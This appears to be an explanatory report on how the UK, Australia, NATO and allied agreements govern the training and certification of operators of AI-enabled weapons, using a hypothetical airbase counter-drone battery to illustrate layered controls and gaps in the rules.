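Part 2 of JSP 936 contains the detailed method for rating ethical risk, but it doesn't appear to be public. AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory, says the general public cannot access Part 2 and tells readers to ask their contact at the ministry. Its companion page, *The UK's AI Principles*, mentions a five-question starting exercise and a library of past projects and the safeguards each team chose.

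The system is harder to judge from outside because Part 2 is private. Readers can see that a "major" risk goes to a ministry-wide committee, but not how likely or harmful an accident must be for the risk to count as major.

In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published an AI Practitioner's Handbook, which fills some of the gaps. The lawyer Tom Whittaker writes in *AI and Defence* that the handbook provides templates for model cards, short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. It also calls for system cards, which record the same information for the whole system. The cards would be excellent teaching material for instructors, especially if the manufacturer had to reissue them with every update. Whittaker reports that the handbook lists training managers among the people who create the right conditions for AI, and that its content on law, ethics and governance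 was still being developed.

### Responsible AI Senior Officers

Responsible AI Senior Officers (RAISOs) are mainly responsible for showing that their organisations comply. The executive board of each major organisation must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), published on 3 October, is the first public summary of these statements and lists 17 organisations with a RAISO. It says that RAISOs oversee training and cultural change, but do not develop, test or certify AI systems and are not responsible for assuring individual systems or using them on operations. A RAISO can therefore confirm that the RAF has a process for training the battery's crew without knowing whether the operator on duty has completed the course.

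The report's main finding on staff is that every organisation reported a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced personnel (SQEP) in its statement, which the report calls the most significant challenge. Most of that discussion concerns specialists who build, buy and assure AI rather than operators. The shortage still affects operators, because the people who write their training courses need someone who can explain what the model gets wrong.

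More than half of the 17 organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. That figure is weak evidence about weapons, since the organisations include the Oil and Pipeline Agency and the UK Hydrographic Office, and the report doesn't identify which ones had the training.

The report contains no figures on operators of AI-enabled weapons, such as how many there are, how many have completed training for their particular system, how they scored or how many retrained after an update. It concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but gives no measure of either. Its summary promises action on "the report's recommendations", but the published version doesn't list them.

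According to the report, some organisations have appointed Responsible AI Officers at working level, who can spread guidance, report AI incidents and pass problems up to the RAISO. These officers could help improve training. If one at the airbase heard that three crews had mistaken the same drone for a rocket, the RAF could correct the training course before an accident.

The ministry is not known to have published a 2026 report. Organisations must still submit their statements every year, but JSP 936 doesn't require the ministry to publish a summary.

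### How much evidence is enough

*AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a 2026 study by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, covers the difficulties of putting JSP 936 into practice. They reviewed and interpreted the requirements in Part 1 and sorted the problems into eight areas, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The areas include human-AI interaction, ethics, and whether the evidence and arguments for a system are adequate. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that JSP 936 is a sound foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills to work well.

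The study examined the policy's requirements, so it can show where teams are likely to struggle, but not how often they do or whether any weapon has been fielded with a poorly trained crew.

Paragraph 6 requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", and leaves the risk owner to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Suppose the battery's safety case needs operators to stop 90% of mistaken attacks, and a trial crew stops 18 out of 20. The policy would allow one risk owner to accept that score and another to ask for 200 runs because the score is compatible with a true rate of only 70%.

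Neither the model's test results nor the operator's exam score measures how well the two perform together. A crew that does well with an accurate model may stop checking it. Paragraph 131 requires assurance for each team when people and AI learn from each other, so the RAF would have to assess every crew separately if the battery adapted to its crew's habits. The policy sets no such requirement for a battery that doesn't adapt, even though two crews may trust the same machine to very different degrees.

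The ministry accepts much of this criticism. Its cover note to JSP 936 says the assurance standards are still developing, and the 2025 Ministry of Defence report describes turning high-level policy into practical guidance for particular uses as "an ongoing task". The report also warns that without appropriate assurance, the forces may use a system before it is safe, or so late that they miss opportunities. The battery's risk owner has to weigh both dangers, which is easier if the safety case states how uncertain the crew's performance is.

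## Australia's system of control

In British policy, one risk owner decides whether the evidence about a weapon and its crew is good enough. Australia divides that decision among many people over the life of the weapon and calls this a system of control. It presented the system to the UN's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons in a 2019 working paper, *Australia's System of Control and applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The paper describes nine stages, two of which include operator training.

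Australia's working paper is a diplomatic document that describes existing practice and contains no orders. In *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, a statement from its UN mission in Geneva before the 2019 talks, Australia called a ban on autonomous weapons premature and asked for more discussion of how modern militaries exercise human control. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, Australia submitted the working paper alongside its 2018 paper, which explained how it reviews new weapons.

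In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Sanders (2024), a legal researcher who served for decades in the Australian Army, calls the system a reframing of the military's existing acquisition and deployment processes. Sanders thinks this lets the forces comply with few extra resources, but that they could also adopt the idea superficially and ignore the particular problems of autonomy. An officer can breach the laws and orders behind the working paper, but not the paper itself.

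### The nine stages

The stage names below come from Devitt and Copeland's *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021). The controls come mostly from *Meaningful human command* (2023), a study of how commanders could prepare orders for autonomous weapons in advance. The last column applies these controls to the airbase battery, assuming that Australia buys it to defend a base against rockets and small drones. The purchase is plausible because the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* describes a counter-drone project worth A$1.3 billion over a decade, for which Defence held a live-fire demonstration in December 2025.

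| Stage | Control it adds | Example for the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and Policy Framework | Law and government direction limit what the forces may develop | The government asks for a weapon to defend bases |
| 2. Design and Development | Designers set the weapon's functions, safeguards and displays | The software holds fire against anything sending a friendly identification signal |
| 3. Testing, Evaluation and Review | Testers measure reliability and look for limitations, and lawyers review the weapon | Trials show how often the battery mistakes a friendly drone for an enemy |
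| 4. Acceptance, Training and Certification | The force accepts the weapon, and personnel have proficiency and legal training | Operators practise stopping mistaken attacks |
| 5. Pre-deployment Selection | Leaders choose weapons for the operation | Headquarters picks the battery for a base with little civilian traffic |
| 6. Weapon Use Parameters | Leaders limit how the weapon will operate | The battery may fire only towards the sea |
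| 7. Pre-deployment Certification and Training | The force prepares for this deployment | The crew practises with the base's own flight paths |
| 8. Strategic and Military Controls for the Use of Force | Rules of engagement, targeting directives and authorisations govern each use | The rules limit which contacts the battery may fire at automatically |
| 9. After-Action Evaluation | The force reviews what happened, using an auditable record | Investigators replay a near miss and correct the course |

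Operators train at stage four to use the weapon and again at stage seven to use it in a particular place. Directive 3000.09 has no separate requirement for training before a deployment. The stage seven training could also partly solve the problem of software updates, because a crew that qualified on an old version could practise on the new one before going abroad. That works only if the instructors use the current software, and it doesn't help with updates that arrive during the deployment.

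"Certification" is as ambiguous here as it is in the American text. *Meaningful human command* lists it at stage four next to software verification and legal review, which suggests that it applies to the weapon, and uses "proficiency and legal training" for people. At stage seven it could apply to the crew, the weapon or both. Authorisation, which enters at stage eight, is separate from qualification. A qualified operator still needs permission to use force, and an order to switch on automatic mode doesn't prove that the operator knows how it works.

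### Training as one safeguard among several

Sanders illustrates the underlying idea with a soldier firing a rifle. Before the shot, the government has directed the forces to acquire the rifle, testers have checked that it performs as expected, and someone has confirmed that this performance meets legal standards. The soldier has learned how to use it and what its limits are, and commanders have set rules on when to fire. Whether the shot is lawful depends on these earlier steps as well as on the soldier's decision.

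Sanders goes further, arguing that with suitable design and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could carry out lawful lethal strikes without any human intervention after the decision to deploy it. If the weapon couldn't properly weigh the military value of a strike against the harm to civilians, an earlier control could prevent its use for such strikes. Under this approach, operators may have less to do during an attack, and the people who test the weapon and set its limits have more responsibility.

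Some invented numbers show how much the battery would depend on training. Suppose its computer mistakes friendly drones for enemy ones 1,000 times over several years. Three controls can prevent an attack: the software's check for an identification signal, the operator, and the rules on automatic fire. Each stops 90% of the mistakes, and they fail independently of one another. The number of attacks on friendly drones is then:

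1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

Now suppose the training fails completely. The simulator never showed a friendly drone, so operators trust the display every time and stop nothing:

1,000 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 10

The battery attacks ten times as many friendly drones as before, but the other two controls still prevent 990 attacks. This is the main advantage of a layered system. Layering also makes bad training hard to notice, because the operator is the last barrier in only ten of the 1,000 cases. A unit could go months without an accident and conclude that its training course was fine.

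### When the layers share a fault

The calculation assumes that the controls fail for unrelated reasons, which may not be true. Suppose every friendly drone in the trials had a working identification transmitter. The testers report that the battery recognises friendly drones, and nobody asks what happens when a transmitter breaks. The software treats a drone that isn't transmitting as a possible enemy, the course teaches operators to do the same, and the rules of engagement allow automatic fire at it. None of the three controls would then stop the battery from firing on a friendly drone with a broken transmitter.

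If such drones account for 5% of the computer's mistakes, each control can still stop 90% of mistakes overall. It misses all of that 5%, plus a share *q* of the rest:

0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.1, so *q* = 0.053

The share of mistakes that gets past all three controls is:

0.05 + 0.95*q*³ = 0.0501

| Situation | Attacks on friendly drones per 1,000 mistakes |
|---|---|
| All three controls work and fail independently | 1 |
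| Operators stop nothing, but the other two controls work | 10 |
| All three controls work but share the blind spot | 50 |

In this example, the shared blind spot does five times as much damage as having no useful training. Testing each control separately wouldn't reveal the blind spot, because each would still score 90%.

The loss of the RAF Tornado in 2003 had some of these features. There were failings in the aircraft's identification equipment, the Patriot computer and the Patriot crew's training.

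The stages are likely to share faults, partly because several of them rely on the same evidence. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes how weapon reviewers consider whether a weapon needs its own practical training or rules of engagement. That is a sensible use of a legal review, but a reviewer who relies on flawed trials could introduce the same mistake into both the training and the rules.

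The Strategist, an Australian defence commentary site, warns that a weapon whose software keeps learning could behave differently after its legal review, which would make the review redundant. The same change might also make the training syllabus and the rules of engagement out of date.

The closest official Australian reply is a commitment to repeat some of the checks. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* reproduces evidence in which Defence said it reviews "new and materially modified" weapons before acquiring them and again before using them on operations. A major software change could therefore trigger another review, although one could argue that routine retraining of the model is not a material change. After-action evaluation could also expose a shared assumption, but possibly not until the battery had shot something down.

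Sanders told the same parliamentary inquiry that when one AI capability depends on another in the targeting process, each needs independent assurance before anyone relies on it. She also called for commanders and decision-makers to be trained in the capabilities' limitations. In her 2024 article, she adds that the forces need to understand how each accepted risk contributes to the total risk.

Independent assurance would help most if the people providing it worked from their own assumptions. For the battery, people who had not designed the trials could write the exam and include a few scenarios with broken transmitters, which would test the course as well as the crew.

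Sanders also raises the objection that responsibility can become too diffuse. The testers may expect the instructors to cover a weakness that the instructors assume the designers have fixed. She proposes defining each person's responsibilities clearly, so that nobody treats legal compliance as someone else's problem.

### The binding rules behind the paper

The strongest legal duty behind the system comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires Australia to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Devitt and Copeland argue that a thorough review of an autonomous weapon includes ensuring that its operators understand its functions, limitations and the likely consequences of using it. In their view, the law requires users to be reasonably confident about how the weapon will behave before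 they deploy it.

Article 36 doesn't mention training, so this is an interpretation. If it is right, Australia's requirement that operators understand the weapon rests partly on international law, and the department couldn't remove it by rewriting a policy. Defence also told Parliament that it will not deploy a weapon it can't use lawfully.

The rules on acquiring and accepting equipment are internal. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Capability Manual* (2022) describes an approach that gives capability managers, who sponsor new equipment, clear authority and accountability for delivering it on time and within budget. If a weapon battery were late and its simulator unfinished, the capability manager would have a reason to accept a shorter operator training course.

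Other rules govern particular parts of the training. In response to a freedom of information request, the Australian Department of Defence (2023) released range orders that support operator training on weapon systems. These would bind an instructor who took the battery's crew to a range for live firing, but they cover range safety and don't include a test of whether the crew can recognise a false track. Under the Australian Defence Force's doctrine on learning, as Devitt and Copeland summarise it, people should be able to recognise cues accurately and respond appropriately. An operator needs those abilities, but the doctrine is too general to serve as a standard for one weapon.

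### What the 2026 AI policy requires

Australia was slow to publish an AI policy for its forces. Devitt and Copeland reported in 2021 that it had not adopted a governance framework for military AI. A later government AI policy excluded the defence portfolio, according to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. On 19 March 2026, Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* reported that Defence had released its own policy.

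The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers AI for fighting and office work, from research to decommissioning. It keeps the idea of layered controls and lists training among the layers, along with policies, processes, procedures, continuing assurance and after-action evaluation. Controls must be in place at every stage of a technology's life and be proportionate to the risk.

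The "Accountable Officer", the official who answers for an AI capability at its current stage, has the main duty on training. This officer must choose a suitable "control model", which describes how people control and interact with the system. The duty includes ensuring that users "are trained and supported" in using the technology, "commensurate with the risk".

"Users" is broader than "operators", the term in the American certification clause. It clearly includes a staff officer who relies on a target-recommendation tool, and probably a commander who switches on a battery's automatic mode. But the Australian policy doesn't require a certificate, an exam, a renewal date or retraining after a software update. An Accountable Officer could decide that a two-hour briefing was proportionate, and an inspector who disagreed would have to argue about the size of the risk.

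The rules on handing over responsibility are stricter. When a capability moves from acquisition into service, for example, the Accountable Officer changes and somebody must document the transfer. First, the outgoing officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the successor. For the battery, that record could give the course writers a list of the model's errors. It would also pass on any false assumption from the trials that nobody had checked.

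The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who may all be far from the battery. They can delegate tasks down the chain of command if they document the delegation, but they remain accountable. For *From hardware to algorithms*, Veñegas interviewed Defence officials about how autonomy can change decisions while commanders stay accountable for the outcomes. Accountable Officers and commanders can both be accountable, but an investigator of a mistaken attack would need to know who was responsible for the crew's training at the time.

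Older automatic weapons may fall outside the policy, because it uses an international definition of AI as a system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output. A ship's gun that follows fixed rules arguably doesn't infer anything. Defence told Parliament that the layered approach applies to all technologies, so the wider system of control still covers the gun.

A 2021 technical report from Defence's science organisation, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, goes further on records, although it doesn't represent the government's views. In Devitt and Copeland's summary, commanders must understand a system's behaviour and possible consequences well enough to use it ethically. The report also recommends that people's training and expertise be "open to scrutiny", and its checklist for project teams includes explaining how the AI works with its operators. A service that followed this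 advice would have to show an auditor what the battery's crew had learned. The 2026 policy contains no equivalent demand.

### Who checks and what the public can see

The department's Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre is responsible for developing ways to monitor compliance with AI policy. For external oversight, the policy lists several parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General, who reports to Parliament on Defence's performance. The policy doesn't require Defence to publish its legal reviews, the names of Accountable Officers or any figures on training.

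The Australian Human Rights Commission told a parliamentary inquiry that Article 36 reviews lack transparency and accountability. No mechanism forces a state to carry out a review, and states that do so need not disclose the result. The commission also wanted an "informed" human, one who knows about automation bias, to oversee any AI that makes critical decisions. The research organisation RAND warned the same inquiry that this bias can affect even trained and experienced people.

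The parliamentary subcommittee concluded that existing international law, including Article 36, is adequate for these weapons. On training, it wrote that Defence "will need to" ensure that personnel can understand the limitations of their systems. This statement doesn't assess any existing training course.

Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan told a later inquiry that the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside crewed ones, was semi-autonomous and that "we always have a person in control of it". The aircraft had by then made more than 100 flights. Hogan was describing how it moves, whereas the American directive uses "semi-autonomous" in a different sense. His answer also did not specify what the person in control has to know. That question will soon affect many more people, because the government has committed more than A$10 billion to uncrewed and autonomous systems. In August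 2025 Defence announced that it was buying 300 drones from Australian companies for A$1.5 million.

Units may also lack official procedures to teach crews at stage seven. An article on The Cove offers five sets of draft procedures for AI-assisted targeting because the formal doctrine process had not yet released any. One article can't show how common the problem is.

Neither the 2026 policy nor this parliamentary evidence shows whether any Australian crew has had the training it needs. The Auditor-General's reports on individual projects may be more specific and are worth searching for the weapon by name. Someone with access to Defence's files could start with the handover record from when the weapon entered service, then compare the limitations listed there with the training syllabus and the rules of engagement. If all three documents cite the same set of trials, the assessor could then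 read the list of what those trials left out.

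## NATO guidance and shared allied commitments

When allied forces defend the same base or share a weapon, each country has to rely on operators that another country trained. NATO, which includes the United States and Britain but not Australia, can help by having its members agree on principles and standards. Each country still trains and certifies its own operators and decides which NATO standards to adopt.

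NATO's *Standardization* (2022) describes a programme that evaluates whole units and reports to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe whether they can carry out their missions. NATO also used its standards to certify units for the NATO Response Force, its rapid-reaction force at the time. Because these checks assess the unit, a battery could pass one even if one of its operators had never seen a false track.

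### Principles for AI and autonomy

*NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Kaushik, 2021) dates NATO's first AI strategy to a defence ministers' meeting on 21 and 22 October 2021. The strategy set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

Governability and explainability are the principles that matter most to operators. Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off the system. Explainability means that the system is "appropriately understandable". For the crew of the airbase battery, both depend on training, because a hold-fire control is of little use to someone who can't tell that the battery is tracking a friendly drone. But the principles describe AI applications and don't make anyone responsible for training the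 people who use them. The revised strategy of July 2024 kept the principles and called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI, which also mainly concerns the systems rather than their operators.

NATO announced in 2022 that it had approved its first autonomy implementation plan. The public summary contains no requirement to train or certify operators, but it calls for allied forces to hold regular exercises and experiments with autonomous systems. Crews would learn from these, although NATO's stated purpose for them is to get the systems deployed "at scale".

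The summary also calls for "appropriate levels of trust" in autonomous systems, including "operational trust". The surrounding text refers to trust in the systems' "performance and benefits", which suggests that NATO was thinking more about too little trust than too much, which was the problem with the Patriot crews of 2003. An instructor could still reasonably take the phrase to mean teaching crews when to distrust the machine.

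One aim of the plan is for NATO members to deploy "systems of systems" together and manage different levels of autonomy within them, which makes common training more urgent. A Dutch operator might then supervise a formation that includes American and Polish drones, each with its own way of handling a lost data link. In the plan, NATO expects its members to adopt shared standards and doctrine over the longer term, and any training requirement would have to come from these.

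For lethal autonomous weapons, NATO also aligns itself with guiding principles that states endorsed at UN talks in 2019. These confirm that international humanitarian law applies to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles don't include a training requirement.

#### The review board's certification standard

NATO made its Data and AI Review Board responsible for putting the six principles into practice. In February 2023 the alliance announced that the board had started work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it hoped to finish by the end of the year. The standard was meant to help companies and institutions check that their AI projects complied with international law and NATO's values.

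The board is not known to have published a finished standard. In March 2026, a handbook from a NATO-affiliated research centre said that allies "will need to converge on minimum standards for safety, testing and human oversight", which suggests that the alliance did not yet have such standards in use.

Even when finished, the standard would certify only the AI project, so an untrained person could still operate a certified target-recognition model. The standard could help training indirectly if it required developers to document a model's limitations in a form that instructors in every member state could use.

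### The training standard for drone operators

NATO has an agreed training standard for people who fly uncrewed aircraft. A short standardization agreement (STANAG), STANAG 4670, records that member nations agree to implement the standard, and a longer publication, ATP-3.3.8.1, contains the training requirements.

The first edition was NATO's *Recommended Guidance for the Training of Designated Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operator (DUO)* (2009). Later titles sound firmer: *Guidance for the Training of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operators* (2014) dropped "recommended", and the current title is *Minimum Training Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operators and Pilots* (2019). The contents may not have become firmer to the same degree. According to the 2014 edition's summary, trainers were to build the standards into their programmes "as appropriate", with no expected need to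 change equipment, personnel or systems. The 2019 edition's stated aim is still to establish "a minimum set of training guidelines".

#### Skill levels

The 2009 edition rates each skill on three scales. The middle column of the table shows the level that it recommends for most tasks.

| Scale | Lowest level | Level for most tasks | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | A: can identify basic facts and terms | C: can analyse facts and draw conclusions | D: can evaluate conditions and make proper decisions |
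| Knowledge of the task | a: can name parts and tools | c: knows when and why to do each step | d: can predict, isolate and resolve problems |
| Performance | 1: needs help with most of the task | 3: can do all of it, with a spot check afterwards | 4: can do it quickly and accurately, and teach others |

An operator at levels C, c and 3 is competent at an ordinary flying task. NATO set the same levels for "airmanship, judgment, & decision-making". It set a slightly lower level for data links, performance level 2, at which the operator may still need help with the hardest parts.

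Those levels look too low for someone supervising an autonomous weapon. An airbase operator who has to decide within seconds whether a track is real needs levels closer to D, d and 4. The scales are still useful because a course writer can use them to record a higher standard for false alarms than for routine checks, and another country can see what that standard was.

The listed skills are mostly about aviation, including weather, fuel planning, radio procedures, instrument flight, recovering from a stall and following an air traffic controller's directions. An operator also has to work well with the rest of the crew. NATO allowed services to leave out skills that a particular aircraft doesn't need. For example, someone who controls a highly automated drone with a keyboard or by pointing and clicking doesn't have to qualify in manual flight. NATO also accepted that the full course would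 cost too much for operators of short-range drones that fly at a few hundred feet.

Highly automated drones require different skills from manually flown ones. In NATO's example, a pilot with manual controls turns the aircraft to a new heading, while the operator of an autonomous aircraft changes the flight plan, watches the display to see what the aircraft does, and intervenes if necessary. This is a fair description of supervisory control that an instructor could adapt to a weapon, although the aircraft in the example chooses only how to fly a route.

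#### Who certifies, and who has to accept the certificate

Under the 2009 text, the military services certify operators who pass written or oral examinations and flight checks. This is stricter than the American directive, which requires no test. NATO also wanted designated examiners to retest every operator periodically in theory and practice, and let each nation set the minimum requirements for staying current.

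The agreement's most valuable clause for a coalition committed nations to recognise each other's operator qualifications on "a specific UAV type" if the operators had trained under the guidelines. A country hosting foreign drones was supposed to accept their operators' certification much as it accepts a visiting pilot's. NATO now has 32 members, so negotiating this separately between each pair would require 496 agreements.

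Because recognition is by type, an operator who qualified on one drone has no automatic right to fly another. This is sensible, but the clause doesn't mention software versions, and two countries could run different target-recognition software on the same model of aircraft. NATO has replaced the 2009 edition, so a unit that wants to rely on this clause needs to check that the current edition still contains it.

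#### Ratification and reservations

A NATO standard doesn't bind every member in the same way. Under AAP-03, the alliance's rulebook for its standards (NATO, 2022), a government can ratify a standard and implement it on a stated schedule or at an unspecified later date, with or without reservations. It can also decline to ratify or decline to take part.

A reservation identifies the parts of the standard that a country does not intend to implement fully or at all. For example, a country might accept the whole drone standard except the periodic retests. It would still count as having ratified, and its operators might hold certificates that looked the same as other countries'. An officer deciding whether to accept those certificates should therefore read the reservations as well as the list of ratifying countries. NATO's standards database has both, along with the dates on which each country's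 army, navy and air force adopted the standard.

The countries supply the entries themselves, and AAP-03 suggests questions they "may" consider when assessing their implementation, such as whether they have added the standard to their training programmes, whether anyone has tested the result, and whether they follow it only on multinational operations. An entry marked "implemented" therefore means that a government says it has adopted the standard, so an assessor would still want to see a syllabus.

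Australia can't ratify a STANAG because it isn't a NATO member. Partner nations can adopt one, and NATO particularly invites those planning to join its operations to do so. NATO cleared the 2009 drone standard for release to Australia, so Australian instructors could use it, but this doesn't prove that Australia adopted it.

#### Armed drones and drones that choose targets

A revision of the standard was under way in 2024. Haider (2024), in *Introducing NATO’s New UAS Training Methodology*, described a draft that sorts drone operations by risk into three categories:

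| Category | Typical operation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A squad flies a small drone within sight and below 400 feet | Basics such as weather, flight rules and safety |
| Specific | A medium-sized drone flies beyond the operator's sight or in controlled airspace | The basics, plus mission planning and handling lost communications |
| Certified | A large drone flies long missions at high altitude, often in international airspace | Comparable to that of a pilot of a crewed aircraft |

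Each feature of an operation adds to a score, and some features also set a minimum category. Haider lists the drone's weight, its weapons and other payloads, whether it carries passengers, the class of airspace, and whether the operator can see the aircraft. A drone with a releasable payload heavier than one kilogram falls into at least the Specific category. A soldier dropping a two-kilogram bomb over an empty range, with the drone in plain sight, would need more than the basic course.

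Read literally, the one-kilogram rule might not cover a loitering munition, because the whole aircraft dives into the target instead of releasing its warhead. Its weapon could still raise the score. Haider doesn't discuss this case.

The listed features don't include autonomy, which is a larger gap for autonomous weapons. Two drones could weigh the same and carry the same bomb through the same airspace, but one might attack only targets its operator selects while the other searches an area and selects its own. By Haider's description, both operators would need the same category of training. The Certified category includes training in "target tracking" and "weapons deployment", but judging by the published accounts, NATO's standard doesn't cover how a machine picks its targets or when an operator should distrust its choice.

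The standard therefore complements national training in autonomous weapons but can't replace it. A service could use it to show that an operator can fly a drone safely among other aircraft, but would need separate evidence that the operator understands the drone's targeting software.

Haider expected final approval of the draft in 2025, but there is no public confirmation that it was approved. A commercial catalogue of standards still lists the 2019 edition as current. Course writers should check NATO's own database, particularly because AAP-03 requires a review of each standard at least every five years, and the 2019 edition was due for one by May 2024.

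They should also check how a document uses the word "operator". Haider points out that in NATO usage an "operator" is the person controlling the aircraft, and a "pilot" is someone who has trained to the standard for crewed aircraft. Under European Union rules, the "operator" is the organisation that owns or rents the drone. An operator's certificate from a European civil authority may therefore cover only a company, and not show whether the person controlling the drone has passed any test.

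### Advice from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre

*The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) contains some of the missing material on autonomy. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) is a research centre in Germany that advises NATO and its members on air and space power. By its own account, the handbook doesn't represent NATO's opinions or policies, so its guidance isn't binding.

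The handbook's advice on supervised weapons is more specific than anything in NATO's published principles. Where an operator must override a machine within a limited time, it recommends clear authority to do so and "realistic training" that rehearses the intervention under time pressure. It also recommends training operators to recognise when the machine's suggestions are wrong. A service could test the airbase crew on this with an exercise in which the commander has already authorised any operator to stop an engagement, a friendly drone appears among the rockets, and the operator has eight seconds to intervene.

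Chochtoulas and colleagues support their advice on overtrust with the Georgetown study of Patriot and Aegis and add no new experiments. They conclude that forces need training and displays that emphasise uncertainty.

The handbook makes a more original point about sharing data within coalitions. The best data for training a military model often come from real missions, but nations classify these data or restrict who may see them, so operators may be unable to pass detailed mission records to a manufacturer or an ally. The handbook warns that models trained on peacetime data may then struggle in combat. The same secrecy can leave gaps in operator training. If American crews discover that a certain decoy works against their battery, a British crew with the same battery may not hear about it, and the British course will continue to omit it.

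### Commitments beyond NATO

The United States, Britain and Australia have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a legally non-binding American initiative that more than 50 states now support. Under the declaration, states should train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments suited to the context. The training should also reduce the risk of automation bias.

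Unlike the American certification clause, the declaration's wording plainly covers the officer who orders the airbase battery into automatic mode. It also covers a staff officer who approves targets that software has recommended, even if the software isn't part of a weapon. All three governments have therefore accepted, at least politically, that commanders need this training.

The declaration gives an inspector little basis for checking compliance. It sets no test, renewal period or reporting duty, and it has no provision for states to accept one another's certificates.

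#### The UN talks on conventional weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2017. The group's 2023 report listed three measures that states should take, when necessary, to comply with international humanitarian law: limiting the types of target, limiting how long, where and on what scale a weapon operates, and giving operators appropriate training and instructions.

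Australia, Britain, the United States and four other countries had proposed draft articles earlier that year, which also treated training as one of the precautions for using these weapons lawfully. The working text that the group's chair circulated in later sessions kept this idea. States have argued much less about training than about what to prohibit and the wording on human control.

The experts' mandate ran up to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The conference's final document is the source to cite for the training language, because states may have adopted, changed or dropped the draft wording. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others support.

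Whatever the conference decided, it can't yet have created a binding duty to train operators, because a new protocol to the convention enters into force only six months after 20 states have consented to be bound by it. Even then, it binds only the states that have consented. In December 2026, an instructor's duties still come from national requirements and existing international law.

### A British crew and an American battery

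Suppose American and British forces share the airbase, and the US Army owns the battery that defends it. Two of the battery's operators fall ill, and the RAF, which has the same type of battery at home, offers two of its own qualified operators to replace them. The American commander needs to know whether their British training qualifies them to operate the American battery.

It would be simpler if the British had brought their own battery and set it up beside the American one, because each country would answer for its own crew and neither would have to recognise the other's certificates. The crews would still need common procedures, since each has to recognise the other country's aircraft. In 2003 a Patriot crew failed to do so and shot down an RAF Tornado. If the American battery may fire automatically in any direction and the British one only towards the sea, controllers in the tower have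 to know which restrictions apply to each battery. The joint training duty in Directive 3000.09 does not bind the RAF.

Putting British operators at the American console raises the question of recognition directly. These are the documents that might answer it:

| Document | Does it make the British training count? |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No. It requires American certification and has no training clause on accepting a foreign certificate |
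| JSP 936 | Only for British purposes. The RAF must judge the operators competent for the role and for this AI |
| STANAG 4670 | No, because the battery is not an aircraft |
| 2023 Political Declaration | No. It commits each state to train its own people adequately |
| UN texts | No. They treat training as a national measure |

None of them settles the matter, so the two countries need a written arrangement of their own. The commander's legal adviser should first check whether one already exists, because allies often have agreements on exchanging personnel or sharing equipment.

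Without one, the safest course is for both countries to approve the operators. The certification clause in Directive 3000.09 refers to "operators" without limiting the word to Americans, so the Army should certify anyone who will use its battery. The RAF would have to check separately that its people were suitably qualified and experienced, because operators who are competent on a British battery may not understand an American one with different software.

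The British operators need not repeat the whole course. The Army could accept the RAF's records as evidence for whatever the two batteries have in common, then teach and test the differences. These might include a newer model that no longer ignores slow drones, a different hold-fire procedure, and American rules of engagement. The operators would remain subject to British law and to any limits the British government had placed on them. If those limits ruled out automatic mode against some targets, the American commander would need to know before the shift.

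Secrecy could still prevent the arrangement from working. If the Army can't release the list of decoys and conditions that confuse the battery, it can't teach the British operators that part of the course, and signing a training record wouldn't make up for it. The commander could leave the console to Americans and give the British operators tasks that don't require the missing information, such as keeping the line to the control tower open.

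STANAG 4670 might solve part of the problem if the system were a drone instead of the battery. If both countries had ratified it without relevant reservations, and the current edition still recognises qualifications by type, the Americans should accept that a British operator can fly that type of drone. They would still have to certify the operator's knowledge of the drone's weapons and targeting software under the directive.

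For a longer loan, the record Australia requires when responsibility for an AI system is transferred would be a useful model. The lender would document the weapon's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the borrower. The two countries could also record the software version and the names of the operators each has approved, and agree that the approval lapses if an update changes how the weapon selects targets.
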